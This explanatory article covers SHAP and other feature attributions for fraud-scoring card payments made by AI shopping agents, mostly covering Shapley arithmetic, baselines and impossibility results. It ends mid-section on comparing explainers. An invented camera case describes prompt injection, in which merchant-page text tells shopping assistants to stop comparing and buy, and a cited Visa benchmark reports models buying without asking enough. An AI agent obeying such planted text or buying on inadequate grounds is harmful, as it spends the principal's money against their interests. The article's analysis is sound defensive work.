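# What SHAP and other feature attributions can and cannot explain about payments made by AI agents

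## A payment made by an AI agent, and two questions about it

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output, such as a number between 0 and 1, by dividing it among the model's inputs. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) does this with a formula from cooperative game theory, and fraud teams use it to explain why a model rated a particular payment as risky. Since late 2025, AI agents have made some card payments. These agents are software systems that can look for a product, pick a shop and pay with little or no help from the person they are buying for. When such a payment looks suspicious, people want to know why the model gave it a high score and why the agent made it, and they can easily mistake an attribution for an answer to both questions.

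### How a card payment gets its risk score

When someone pays by card, the shop's payment provider sends a request over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The issuer has to approve or refuse the request while the customer waits. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers of control. First, the terminal checks things like the PIN, the card's status and the available balance. Blocking rules then refuse some requests, such as an internet payment on an unsecured website. The third layer is a set of scoring rules written by investigators. One such rule sets the fraud score to 0.95 if the previous purchase was on another continent less than an hour earlier. The fourth layer is a statistical model that has learned from past payments, and the fifth is the investigators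 themselves.

SHAP is used at the fourth layer, where a scoring model takes in a transaction record, the set of fields that describe one payment. Some fields come straight from the request, such as the amount, the time and the merchant. The issuer computes others from the card's history, such as the average spend, the number of purchases that day and the place of the last purchase. The model outputs a risk score, usually from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent.

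The Handbook describes a model that runs just after authorisation, so a high score can block the card but comes too late to stop that payment. Visa (2022) advertises earlier risk scores, produced while the payment is still "in-flight" and based on more than 500 attributes and two years of account history. Issuers can add their own rules, and Visa's *Risk solutions for issuers* lists a tool for declining high-risk purchases and flagging suspicious ones for investigation.

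A score leads to a decision only once somebody sets a threshold. With two thresholds, the issuer approves payments that score below the lower one, declines those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person for review. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) uses the same three outcomes in a prototype for agent payments, but the prototype rejects payments that break an explicit limit on what the agent may do and sends those that only look risky to review.

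Setting the thresholds involves a trade-off between stopping fraud and letting genuine payments through. The payment company Stripe gave rough figures for its issuers' fraud tools on a documentation page that it has since retired. At settings meant to stop as much fraud as possible, the tools caught 25–30% of fraud by transaction volume, and only 10–15% of the payments they flagged were fraudulent. At settings meant to let more payments through, they caught 10–15% of fraud, and 25–30% of the payments they flagged were fraudulent. Most flagged payments were therefore genuine at either setting. Other scoring systems may do better, but a high score is still a reason to look at a payment, not proof that anything was wrong with it.

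Investigators usually check a payment by phoning the cardholder to ask about the purchase. They then label the payment "genuine" or "fraudulent", and the model learns from these labels.

### What an agent does before it pays

An AI agent, usually built on a language model, pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a web browser. The person or firm it acts for is its principal.

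The steps form a loop. At any moment the agent is in some state, which for a language-model agent is mostly the text it has to work from: the principal's instruction, its own earlier messages, the pages it has opened so far. From that state it takes an action, perhaps running a search or filling in a form. Back comes an observation, such as a list of results, and the observation becomes part of the next state. Writing *s* for states, *a* for actions and *o* for observations, one run of the agent is the sequence

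*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *s*₂, …

and this sequence is the agent's trajectory. Observations are largely text that other people wrote. A merchant's product page enters the agent's state alongside the principal's instruction, and nothing in the loop itself guarantees that the agent will treat one as an order and the other as mere information.

A real trajectory can be very short. In September 2026, a customer of Danske Bank asked an agent to book a coffee tasting on Priceless.com, a site that Mastercard runs. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment* reports that the agent made the booking and paid with the customer's card after the customer explicitly approved the transaction. The agent had little to decide. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, describes a purchase that leaves the agent much more to decide. A consumer tells an assistant to find the best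 deal on running shoes. The agent does the research, compares products, fills a cart and pays, and the consumer receives shoes they would never have picked. Every choice an agent makes before it submits the payment is an upstream decision, including which shops to search, which page to trust, and when to stop comparing and buy.

Very little of this reaches the issuer. At checkout the agent hands over the card credentials, and the merchant's provider builds an authorisation request that includes the amount, time and merchant. The search results and the rejected shops stay with whoever runs the agent, if anyone keeps them.

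The networks have begun adding information to the payment record. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets the merchant and the issuer know that an agent is buying, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026), and some schemes attach a mandate, a signed record of what the principal authorised. On a panel in India, Pramod Mulani of the payments firm Juspay said the industry was still working out what information has to move through the system to verify a consumer's intent, as Rai (2026) reported in *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules*. Visa's country manager, Rishi Chhabra, wanted transactions to be traceable from the consumer's first instruction to the agent's actions before anybody assigns responsibility for a mistake.

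### How far agent-made payments have come

Payments made by AI agents exist but are rare. Mastercard's chief executive announced the first one on its network in October 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Mastercard agentic commerce is here* (2025). That December, Visa counted "hundreds" of controlled transactions with partners and predicted that millions of people would buy through agents by the 2026 holidays, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. In its call on the third quarter of 2026, Mastercard still spoke of "early days". According to The Paypers' summary of the company's position, volumes are not yet significant but are growing from week to week. In November, Visa extended its Agentic Ready programme, which is still for testing transactions, to merchants and their payment providers, with more than 140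 participants.

Surveys of shoppers are consistent with this. Caila Schwartz of the software company Salesforce said after Black Friday that one in five shoppers now starts a search in an AI tool, but only about 8% have let an agent buy something for them (KTVU, *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*). If the 8% figure is roughly right, millions of people have probably bought something through an agent, as Visa predicted, but Mastercard's remarks suggest that they don't do so often.

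A much larger figure also circulated that month. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) reported that AI agents could account for around a fifth of the week's online sales, or $75.8 billion. This forecast came from Salesforce too, and IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) describes it more carefully, saying that AI and agents would *influence* 21% of sales. Influence can mean that a chatbot recommended a product that a person then bought in the usual way, so the figure doesn't measure how many payments agents make.

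People may have good reason to hold back. In November Visa published a benchmark in which 22 AI models attempted 15 shopping tasks. A model had to find out through conversation what the customer needed, then recommend a suitable product or decline to buy. The models passed 57.2% of runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. So in roughly 23% of all runs, the model bought something on a basis that Visa judged inadequate, either because the product did not fit or because the model had not asked enough to know. The models were also inconsistent. Each attempted every task three times, and all three attempts succeeded only 34.2% of the time. Visa sells services for this market, and the test does not yet include checkout or payment. It covers only the earlier steps of a purchase, which are the ones issuers know least about.

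### One camera, two histories

The following case is invented. A woman tells her shopping assistant to buy a camera for under $500. The assistant buys one for $480 at 02:10, from a merchant where she has never shopped before. The issuer's model gives the payment a risk score of 0.80, and the issuer sends the payment to a reviewer. Two trajectories could have led to this payment.

| Stage | History A | History B |
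|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Buy a camera for under $500 | The same |
| Search | The agent looks at several shops | The agent looks at several shops |
| Comparison | It compares prices and finds the best offer at this merchant | It opens this merchant's page before it has finished comparing |
| Merchant's page | An ordinary product description | A product description, plus text telling shopping assistants to stop comparing and buy here |
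| Checkout | $480 at 02:10 | The same |
| Transaction record | Amount, time, merchant new to the cardholder | The same |
| Risk score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In history A, the agent did what its principal asked. In history B, somebody else's text steered it, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The agent stayed within budget in both, so the woman can't tell from the receipt which history occurred. The reviewer can't tell either, because the fields in the transaction record have the same values in A and B, and the scoring model, which receives only those fields, gives the same score.

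If the reviewer asks why the scoring model gave 0.80, the answer lies in the payment's fields and what the model learned about them from earlier payments. Ogunsusi used a large synthetic set of card transactions in which fraud was more common late at night. SHAP showed that the amount was the trained model's strongest predictor, and that night-time activity and the card's earlier history also moved the score. For the camera payment, SHAP might attribute most of the 0.80 to the unfamiliar merchant and the hour. That explanation could be entirely correct about the model, and the payment could still be innocent. As Rai notes, an agent can watch a price and buy once it falls below a set figure, and the price can fall at any hour, including ten past two.

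Suppose the reviewer instead asks why the agent made this purchase. The answer is in the agent's trajectory, and it differs between the histories. In A, the merchant had the best offer, while in B, the merchant's page contained text that cut the agent's comparison short. The hour and the newness of the merchant may have had nothing to do with the purchase. A shopping agent doesn't necessarily have its principal's purchase history or use it to choose a merchant.

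These questions are about two different systems. The issuer or the card network runs the scoring model, which takes in one record and returns one number. The company behind the assistant runs the agent, which takes in an instruction and a series of web pages and produces a series of actions. The agent chose the camera and the shop before the scoring model received anything, so the score of 0.80 did not affect those choices. The agent's choices can affect the score, but only through the few fields in the record.

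In a dispute, the money often depends on the answer to the question about the agent. The article on Mondaq lists three situations that could explain a disputed agent payment: a legitimate agent misread its instructions, a criminal took control of a legitimate agent, or a criminal's agent posed as a legitimate one. The legal outcomes could be very different, and the three may be hard to tell apart early in a dispute. Ogunsusi found a similar difficulty in simulation, even with fields for the agent's identity, trust level and spending limit added to the record. The prototype detected 99.73% of impostor agents and every case in which an agent went outside its permitted scope. It detected 72.27% of compromised agents, meaning legitimate agents that someone was misusing, and approved 27.29% of their payments outright. These percentages come from simulated attacks and may not carry over to real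 payments. It is still plausible that compromised agents are the hardest to detect, because they hold valid credentials and can stay within their limits, as the agent in history B does.

The usual phone call would not help the reviewer much here. In either history, if the woman were asked whether the purchase was hers, she would probably say yes, she had told her assistant to buy a camera for under $500. The investigator would then label the payment "genuine", and in history B the scoring model would later learn from that label.

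## How SHAP divides a risk score among transaction fields

SHAP divides the camera payment's score of 0.80 among the fields of its transaction record using the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the fields as the players and divides among them the difference between this payment's score and the model's average score.

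### The Shapley value

The rule needs a number for every set of players, including the empty set. For a payment, write *v*(*S*) for the expected risk score when the fields in the set *S* have this payment's values and the model gets no information about the rest. With *n* fields in all, the Shapley value of field *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

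where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*.

The right-hand bracket is the change in the expected score when field *i* is added to the fields already in *S*. This change usually depends on which fields are already there, so the formula averages it over all the orders in which the fields could be added one at a time, with each order equally likely. The number of fields in *S* is |*S*|, and they can be added in |*S*|! orders (a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1). There are (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders for the fields added after *i*, and *n*! orders in total. The fraction is therefore the probability that exactly the fields in *S* are added before *i*, and *φᵢ* is the average change in the expected score when *i* is added.

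Shapley justified the rule with axioms, conditions that a fair division ought to meet. In their usual modern form there are four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to *v*(all fields) − *v*(no fields).
- Symmetry: two fields that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Null player: a field that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. For a model that sums the outputs of many small models, this means one can compute the shares for each small model and add them up.

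Only the Shapley value meets all four axioms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms single out the Shapley value of a game even when they apply only to games built by adding and subtracting that game's own subgames. A reviewer with a single payment to explain therefore doesn't need to assume that the axioms hold for every other game.

### The camera payment, worked through

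Suppose the record has three fields: an amount of $480 (A), a time of 02:10 (N, for night) and a merchant new to the cardholder (M). The payment and the expected scores are invented.

| Fields in *S* | Expected score *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| A | 0.17 |
| N | 0.10 |
| M | 0.15 |
| A, N | 0.30 |
| A, M | 0.45 |
| N, M | 0.30 |
| A, N, M | 0.80 |

Three fields can be added in six orders. In the order A, N, M, adding the amount raises the expected score from 0.05 to 0.17, adding the hour raises it to 0.30, and adding the merchant raises it to 0.80. The other rows are calculated the same way.

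| Order of arrival | Amount adds | Hour adds | Merchant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, M | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| A, M, N | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| N, A, M | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| N, M, A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| M, A, N | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| M, N, A | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The formula gives the same results without listing the orders. For the amount, it gives (2/6)(0.12) + (1/6)(0.20) + (1/6)(0.30) + (2/6)(0.50) = 0.29. The three SHAP values sum to 0.75, the difference between 0.05 and 0.80.

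Any single row also sums to 0.75, and a rule that always used the order A, N, M would satisfy efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity. It would violate symmetry, because it would treat two fields differently merely because one came earlier in the list.

The rows differ so much because the fields matter mostly in combination. On their own, the three fields would raise the score by 0.12, 0.05 and 0.10, a total of only 0.27. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposed a finer breakdown that gives a number to each pair of fields as well as to each field. For the camera payment, its formula assigns 0.24 to the pairing of amount and merchant, 0.16 to hour and merchant, and 0.14 to amount and hour. That leaves 0.10 for the amount by itself, 0.03 for the hour and 0.08 for the merchant. An ordinary SHAP value splits each pair's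 number equally between its two fields, so a reviewer who sees only 0.29, 0.18 and 0.28 can't tell that most of the score comes from combinations.

### What SHAP added, and why it is fast for tree models

Researchers had explained individual predictions with Shapley values before SHAP existed. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing explanation methods all produced the same kind of object, a constant plus one number per input:

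*g*(*z*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁*z*₁ + … + *φₙzₙ*

Here *zᵢ* is 1 if input *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. They argued that Shapley values give the only explanation of this form with three desirable properties. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, means that the numbers add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every set of other inputs, the input's number must not fall.

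Consistency goes back to Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, which showed that a similar condition can replace the additivity and null player axioms. Young kept the symmetry axiom, but Lundberg and Lee dropped it as redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the model multiplies three inputs that all equal 1. If the inputs are always introduced in the same order, the last one gets all the credit. This division has Lundberg and Lee's three properties but isn't the Shapley value. The theorem holds if symmetry is also required.

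Lundberg and Lee also defined *v*(*S*) for a prediction model as the expected output given the inputs in *S*, and they named the resulting attributions SHAP values. Their Kernel SHAP method estimates SHAP values for any model by running the model on many sets of inputs and fitting a weighted linear regression to the results.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which scores many altered copies of a record and fits a simple model to the results. Copies closer to the original get more weight. These weights follow a rule of thumb, so the amounts LIME assigns to the fields may not add up to the score and can violate consistency.

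Computing the Shapley formula directly is infeasible for a record with many fields. Three fields make eight sets, but the 500 attributes behind Visa's scores would make 2⁵⁰⁰, a number with 151 digits. Many fraud models are ensembles of decision trees, though, and a shortcut called TreeSHAP works for these. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record's fields, such as whether the amount is above $300, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds up the numbers from all its trees.

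To find *v*(*S*) for a tree, TreeSHAP works down from the top. At a question about a field in *S*, it follows the branch that matches this payment's answer. At a question about any other field, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the number of training records that went down it. Repeating this for every set would take time proportional to *TL*2*ᴹ*, where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in a tree and *M* the number of fields. Lundberg and colleagues instead handle all the sets in one pass. At each branch, the algorithm records the proportion of sets that would go that way, separately for each set size because the Shapley weights depend on size. This takes time proportional to *TLD*², where *D* is the depth of the deepest tree. They explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, over 100 fields, in 0.08 seconds.

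An older method for trees was also fast, but it considered features only in the order the tree splits on them. In one published example, a model gives a disease risk of 80 to a patient with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else, with an average of 20. A modified model adds 10 for any patient with a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, cough's credit falls from 40 to 25 under the older method, even though the modified model relies on cough more, while under TreeSHAP it rises from 30 to 35.

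TreeSHAP's values, often described as exact, are exact only for a given way of leaving a field out. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), which applied TreeSHAP to a model of simulated mobile payments, calls them exact "under a specified explanation formulation". Averaging over branches using training counts is one way to leave a field out. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes another, which replaces the training counts with a set of background records. Its experiments used 200 such records. Both methods give exact values, but those values can differ.

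SHAP attributions also depend on the scale of the model's output. Tree-based fraud models often add up their trees' outputs on a log-odds scale and then convert the total into a probability. Attributions for that total add up to a difference in log-odds, and there is no simple way to convert them exactly into attributions that add up to a difference in probability.

### Leaving a field out

Most scoring models can't run on a record with a missing field, so each field that *S* leaves out needs a substitute value. SHAP's users choose between two main ways to supply it.

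The interventional approach keeps the fields in *S* as they are in this payment and fills in the others from a collection of background payments, called the baseline. For the camera payment, *v*(M) is the model's average score on the background payments after the merchant in each is changed to a new one. In symbols, *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x_S*, *X*_rest)], where *f* is the model, *x_S* is this payment's values for the fields in *S*, and *X*_rest is the background payments' values for the other fields.

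The conditional approach averages the scores of unaltered payments whose merchant was new, so *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*]. If people tend to spend more than usual at new merchants, the average also reflects those larger amounts.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a very small model to show how much the results can differ. The model takes two fields, which are always equal and are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For example, field 1 might mark a merchant as new, while field 2 marks the absence of earlier purchases there. The model outputs the value of field 1, and both fields are 1 in the record to be explained.

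| Fields in *S* | Interventional *v*(*S*) | Conditional *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Field 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row for field 2. In the interventional approach, fixing field 2 has no effect on the output because field 1 still varies over the background records, so field 1 gets 0.5 and field 2 gets 0. In the conditional approach, field 2 being 1 implies that field 1 is also 1. Whichever field is added first is therefore credited with the whole 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each field 0.25.

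So a field that the model never uses can get half the credit. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to *v*, not to the model, and field 2 does change *v* under the conditional approach. The axioms guarantee a unique division for a given *v*, but they don't determine which *v* to use.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to estimate, they suggested treating the fields as independent, which turns the calculation into the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the original definition was wrong. They reasoned that only a scoring model's inputs cause its output, so even if new merchants and large amounts tend to occur together, that correlation doesn't affect how the model computes a score. To measure one input's effect, they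 would set that input and let the others vary as they did before. On this view, researchers who found better ways to estimate the conditional expectations were making SHAP worse.

They supported this with experiments on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional values came closer to this standard. But for a linear model the standard is the formula for the interventional value, so the experiments shouldn't persuade anyone who prefers the conditional approach, and the case for interventional values has to rest on the causal argument.

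Sundararajan and Najmi found a more practical problem with the conditional approach. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, the other seven still received credit. The results also depended heavily on how many records shared a value. Suppose no other payment had the same amount, time or merchant as the camera payment. Fixing any one field would then single out this payment, so the first field fixed would take the whole 0.75. Averaged over all orders, each field would get 0.25 regardless of how the model used it. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi could not say how close the values should be. Because the different versions of the Shapley value disagree so much, they concluded that the Shapley value's uniqueness means little for explaining models.

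The interventional approach can feed the model records that could never occur. In Sharma's data, the inputs include the amount, the recipient's balance before and after the payment, and a discrepancy calculated from all three. Replacing only the amount leaves a discrepancy that no longer matches the other fields. The model saw no such records in training, so its scores for them may be meaningless. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured conditional values in risk management for this reason, since interventional values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

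Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that each approach suits a different purpose, and tested this on two problems. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by both interventional and conditional SHAP values. They then set the features to their average values one by one, from the top of each ranking down. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one placed some features high that the model hardly used. In the second, they simulated patients whose response to a drug depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited the unused ones. This makes it more useful to a biologist who is looking for genes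 to test and has little interest in that particular model.

A fraud reviewer asking why the model gave a score of 0.80 is closer to the loan applicant than to the biologist, because the question is about one model. Giving credit to a field that the model ignores would mislead the reviewer. Interventional values are therefore the better default, with a check for impossible records where fields are tightly linked. Conditional values are still useful in auditing because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they can give credit to a sensitive characteristic that the developers left out of the model if other fields act as proxies for it.

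*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues instead that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It splits each value into a direct effect and an effect that works through related features. In the two-field example, all of field 2's 0.25 would be indirect. Even so, the paper prefers interventional values for its courtroom example. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for how a change in one feature causes changes in others, which requires someone to supply the causal relations. Interventional and conditional values agree when the fields are independent of one another, but payment fields rarely are.

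### Changing the baseline

A fraud team that uses the interventional approach still has to choose the background payments. Suppose the eight expected scores for the camera payment are interventional and use the issuer's ordinary payments as the background. If only the amounts of those background payments are changed, all to $480, the expected score with no fields known becomes 0.17, the old value of *v*(A), and knowing the amount no longer changes the expected score. Setting every background time to 02:10, or every background merchant to a new one, has similar effects.

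| Baseline | Starting score | Amount | Hour | New merchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer's ordinary payments | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| The same, with every amount $480 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| The same, with every time 02:10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| The same, with every merchant new | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |

The amount has the largest SHAP value in the top row and a value of zero in the row below it, although the payment, the model and the score of 0.80 are the same throughout. Each row is correct, because SHAP values always depend on the baseline the score is compared with, and the rows use different baselines.

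A single record can also serve as the baseline, but choosing one is awkward. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the common use of a record of zeros, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For a payment, it could mean a $0 purchase at midnight. Averaging over many background payments is easier to defend. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that an interventional SHAP value is the average of the attributions obtained by comparing the payment with each background payment separately.

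Sundararajan and Najmi think it is useful to be able to choose the baseline. A bank that refuses a loan could compare the applicant with someone of the same age, so that the explanation attributes the refusal only to things the applicant can change. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which studies simple neural networks, points out that the starting score matters when a decision depends on a particular output. Suppose a card issuer reviews every payment that scores above 0.60. With ordinary payments as the baseline, the SHAP values explain the rise from 0.05 to 0.80, most of which is below the threshold. To explain only the 0.20 above the threshold, the issuer could use a baseline of payments whose scores average 0.60.

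## What attributions can and cannot tell a fraud reviewer

Attributions are good for finding which fields raised or lowered a particular score. Suppose the reviewer of the camera payment learns that the merchant isn't new, because the cardholder bought from it for years under its old name. The wrong entry added 0.28 to the score, so it is worth correcting the field and scoring the payment again.

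Attributions can also help developers check the model. Averaging each field's absolute SHAP value over many payments shows which fields the model relies on most. Sharma did this for 2,000 simulated mobile payments and a model with 79 inputs. The number of different accounts that had sent money to the recipient ranked ninth, with an average of 0.40. Another 64 inputs came from an algorithm that summarises an account's position in the payment network, and the largest of these averaged only 0.013. Three other inputs averaged zero. A developer seeing this ranking might well remove most of those 67 inputs.

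A ranking can also show that a model relies on a particular field, but someone who knows how payments work has to decide whether it should. In Sharma's simulated data, the sender's balance changed by almost exactly the amount sent in 99.45% of fraudulent payments, compared with 21.3% of genuine ones. The simulator produced this pattern, and real fraud is unlikely to follow it. The model's Average Precision (a measure of how well it ranks fraud above everything else) was 0.998 out of 1 with the sender's balance among its inputs and 0.768 without it. Sharma noticed the problem because the model performed suspiciously well, although a SHAP ranking would probably have put the balance fields near the top. Removing only the calculated discrepancy between the balance change and the amount sent would not have been enough, because the trees could work it out again from the balances and the amount.

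### What would have cleared the payment

Attributions are much less helpful when a reviewer wants to know what change would have cleared the payment. Suppose the issuer reviews every payment that scores 0.40 or more. The amount has the largest SHAP value, 0.29, so the reviewer might guess that a cheaper camera would have gone through. In the three-field example this guess is right on average, because the expected score is 0.30 when ordinary amounts replace the $480 and the hour and merchant stay the same.

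A second model only adds. It starts at 0.05 and adds 0.29 for the amount, 0.18 for the hour and 0.28 for the merchant, which again makes 0.80. Its SHAP values for this payment are the same as the original model's, but with an ordinary amount its expected score would be 0.51, and the payment would still go to review.

| Fields reset to ordinary values | Expected score, original model | Expected score, additive model |
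|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Amount | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Hour | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Merchant | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Amount and hour | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Amount and merchant | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Hour and merchant | 0.17 | 0.34 |

In the original model, either an ordinary amount or a familiar merchant is enough on its own. In the additive model, no single change is enough, but any two are. A reviewer who sees only the attributions can't tell which of these models produced the score.

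The attributions match because a SHAP value is an average of what a feature adds. To predict how the original model would have scored a cheaper camera, the reviewer needs the 0.50 that the amount adds once the hour and the merchant are known, not the average of 0.29. In the additive model the amount always adds 0.29, so the average is the right number.

The finer breakdown into pairs of fields would help here. For the original model, subtracting the amount's own number and those of its two pairs from 0.80 gives 0.32, close to the correct 0.30. For the additive model, every pair gets zero. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and a record with 500 fields has 124,750.

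### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the difficulty extends well beyond a few examples. Their theorems cover any attribution method with two properties. The first, completeness, is another name for efficiency, the rule about what the shares add up to. The second, linearity, means that if a model adds up separate functions of single fields, each field gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method used mostly on neural networks.

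Suppose a reviewer uses the amount's attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls as the amount increases around $480. Let *p* be the reviewer's chance of being right when the score rises, and *q* the chance of being right when it falls, each for the least favourable model of its kind. According to the main theorem,

*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than the coin.

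Two invented models that use only the amount show why.

| Amount | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $430 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| $480 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $530 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average over background payments, all under $200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SHAP value of the amount at $480 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Spending $50 less lowers the score in model 1 and raises it in model 2, yet the attribution is 0.75 in both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can build a model with any combination of behaviour near the payment and attribution, by adjusting what the model does far away, where the background payments are, until the average gives the chosen attribution. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing a field would increase the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that changing the field would leave the score unchanged.

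The theorem assumes that some background payments lie outside the range the reviewer is asking about, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Attributions do reveal how linear models behave, because those models don't satisfy it. Tree ensembles fall outside the theorem as stated, because their scores change in steps rather than along slopes, but the same argument works with steps. A single decision tree could produce either column of the table above.

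A result about the least favourable model may not apply to the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more ordinary ones. They first analysed a very simple family of models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random. For some baselines, the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 did not match the sign of the slope in between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they picked 20 examples, shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the change in output with what a user would have inferred from the attributions. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output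 was most sensitive. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably. None of the models was a tree ensemble, so it remains unclear how often TreeSHAP would mislead someone about a fraud model.

The same paper recommends choosing a precise question and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and the aim is to detect whether shifting the input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. According to the paper, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a change more than 90% of the time when ten features vary together. With one feature, its formula gives 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, after five runs.

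This guarantee doesn't carry over to tree ensembles, since their scores can jump, but an even simpler method works for them. The score stays constant between the values at which the trees split on a field, so an issuer could try one amount from each gap and find every amount at which the camera payment would have scored below 0.40. For each amount, the issuer would also have to recalculate any fields that depend on it.

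*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result. It argues that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on rather complex functions, and shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. For the camera payment, "a large amount at a new merchant" could get one number. This would be closer to how the original model works, but a person or an algorithm has to choose the groups.

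### A field that decides the score and gets zero

Critics of SHAP have also built tiny models in which the only field that matters for a prediction gets an attribution of zero. Here is an invented example with two fields and four equally common kinds of payment.

| Merchant | Hour | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New | Day | 0.50 |
| New | Night | 0.50 |
| Known | Day | 0.20 |
| Known | Night | 0.60 |

The payment to explain was made at night to a new merchant and scores 0.50. Any payment to a new merchant scores 0.50 regardless of the hour, so the merchant field alone is enough to determine this score. The average score over all four kinds of payment is 0.45, which leaves a difference of 0.05 to divide between the merchant and hour fields.

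If the merchant is added first, it raises the expected score from 0.45 to 0.50, and the hour then adds nothing. If the hour is added first, it raises the expected score to 0.55, the average of the two night-time scores, and the merchant then lowers it to 0.50. The merchant's contributions of +0.05 and −0.05 average to zero, so the attribution assigns the whole 0.05 increase to the hour, even though the hour makes no difference here.

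SHAP's defenders can reasonably reply that SHAP explains how this payment differs from the average one, and that the zero is correct for that comparison. A new merchant is riskier than a known one by day and safer by night, and here the two effects cancel. Someone who cares only about night-time payments can use those as the baseline, which gives the merchant −0.05 and the hour zero. SHAP's defenders could add that effects may rarely cancel this exactly in practice.

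On this account, the arithmetic is sound, but a SHAP value of zero doesn't mean that a field was irrelevant, though people often read it that way. Choosing a better baseline also requires knowing beforehand that the merchant's effect depends on the hour, which is the kind of thing a reviewer would usually look at an explanation to find out.

### Different explainers pick different fields

A reviewer who uses a second explanation method to confirm the first may get a different list of fields. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods on the fraud model of a large online retailer: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is based on the older, order-dependent method for trees. For each payment, each method listed the six fields, out of 111, with the largest contributions.

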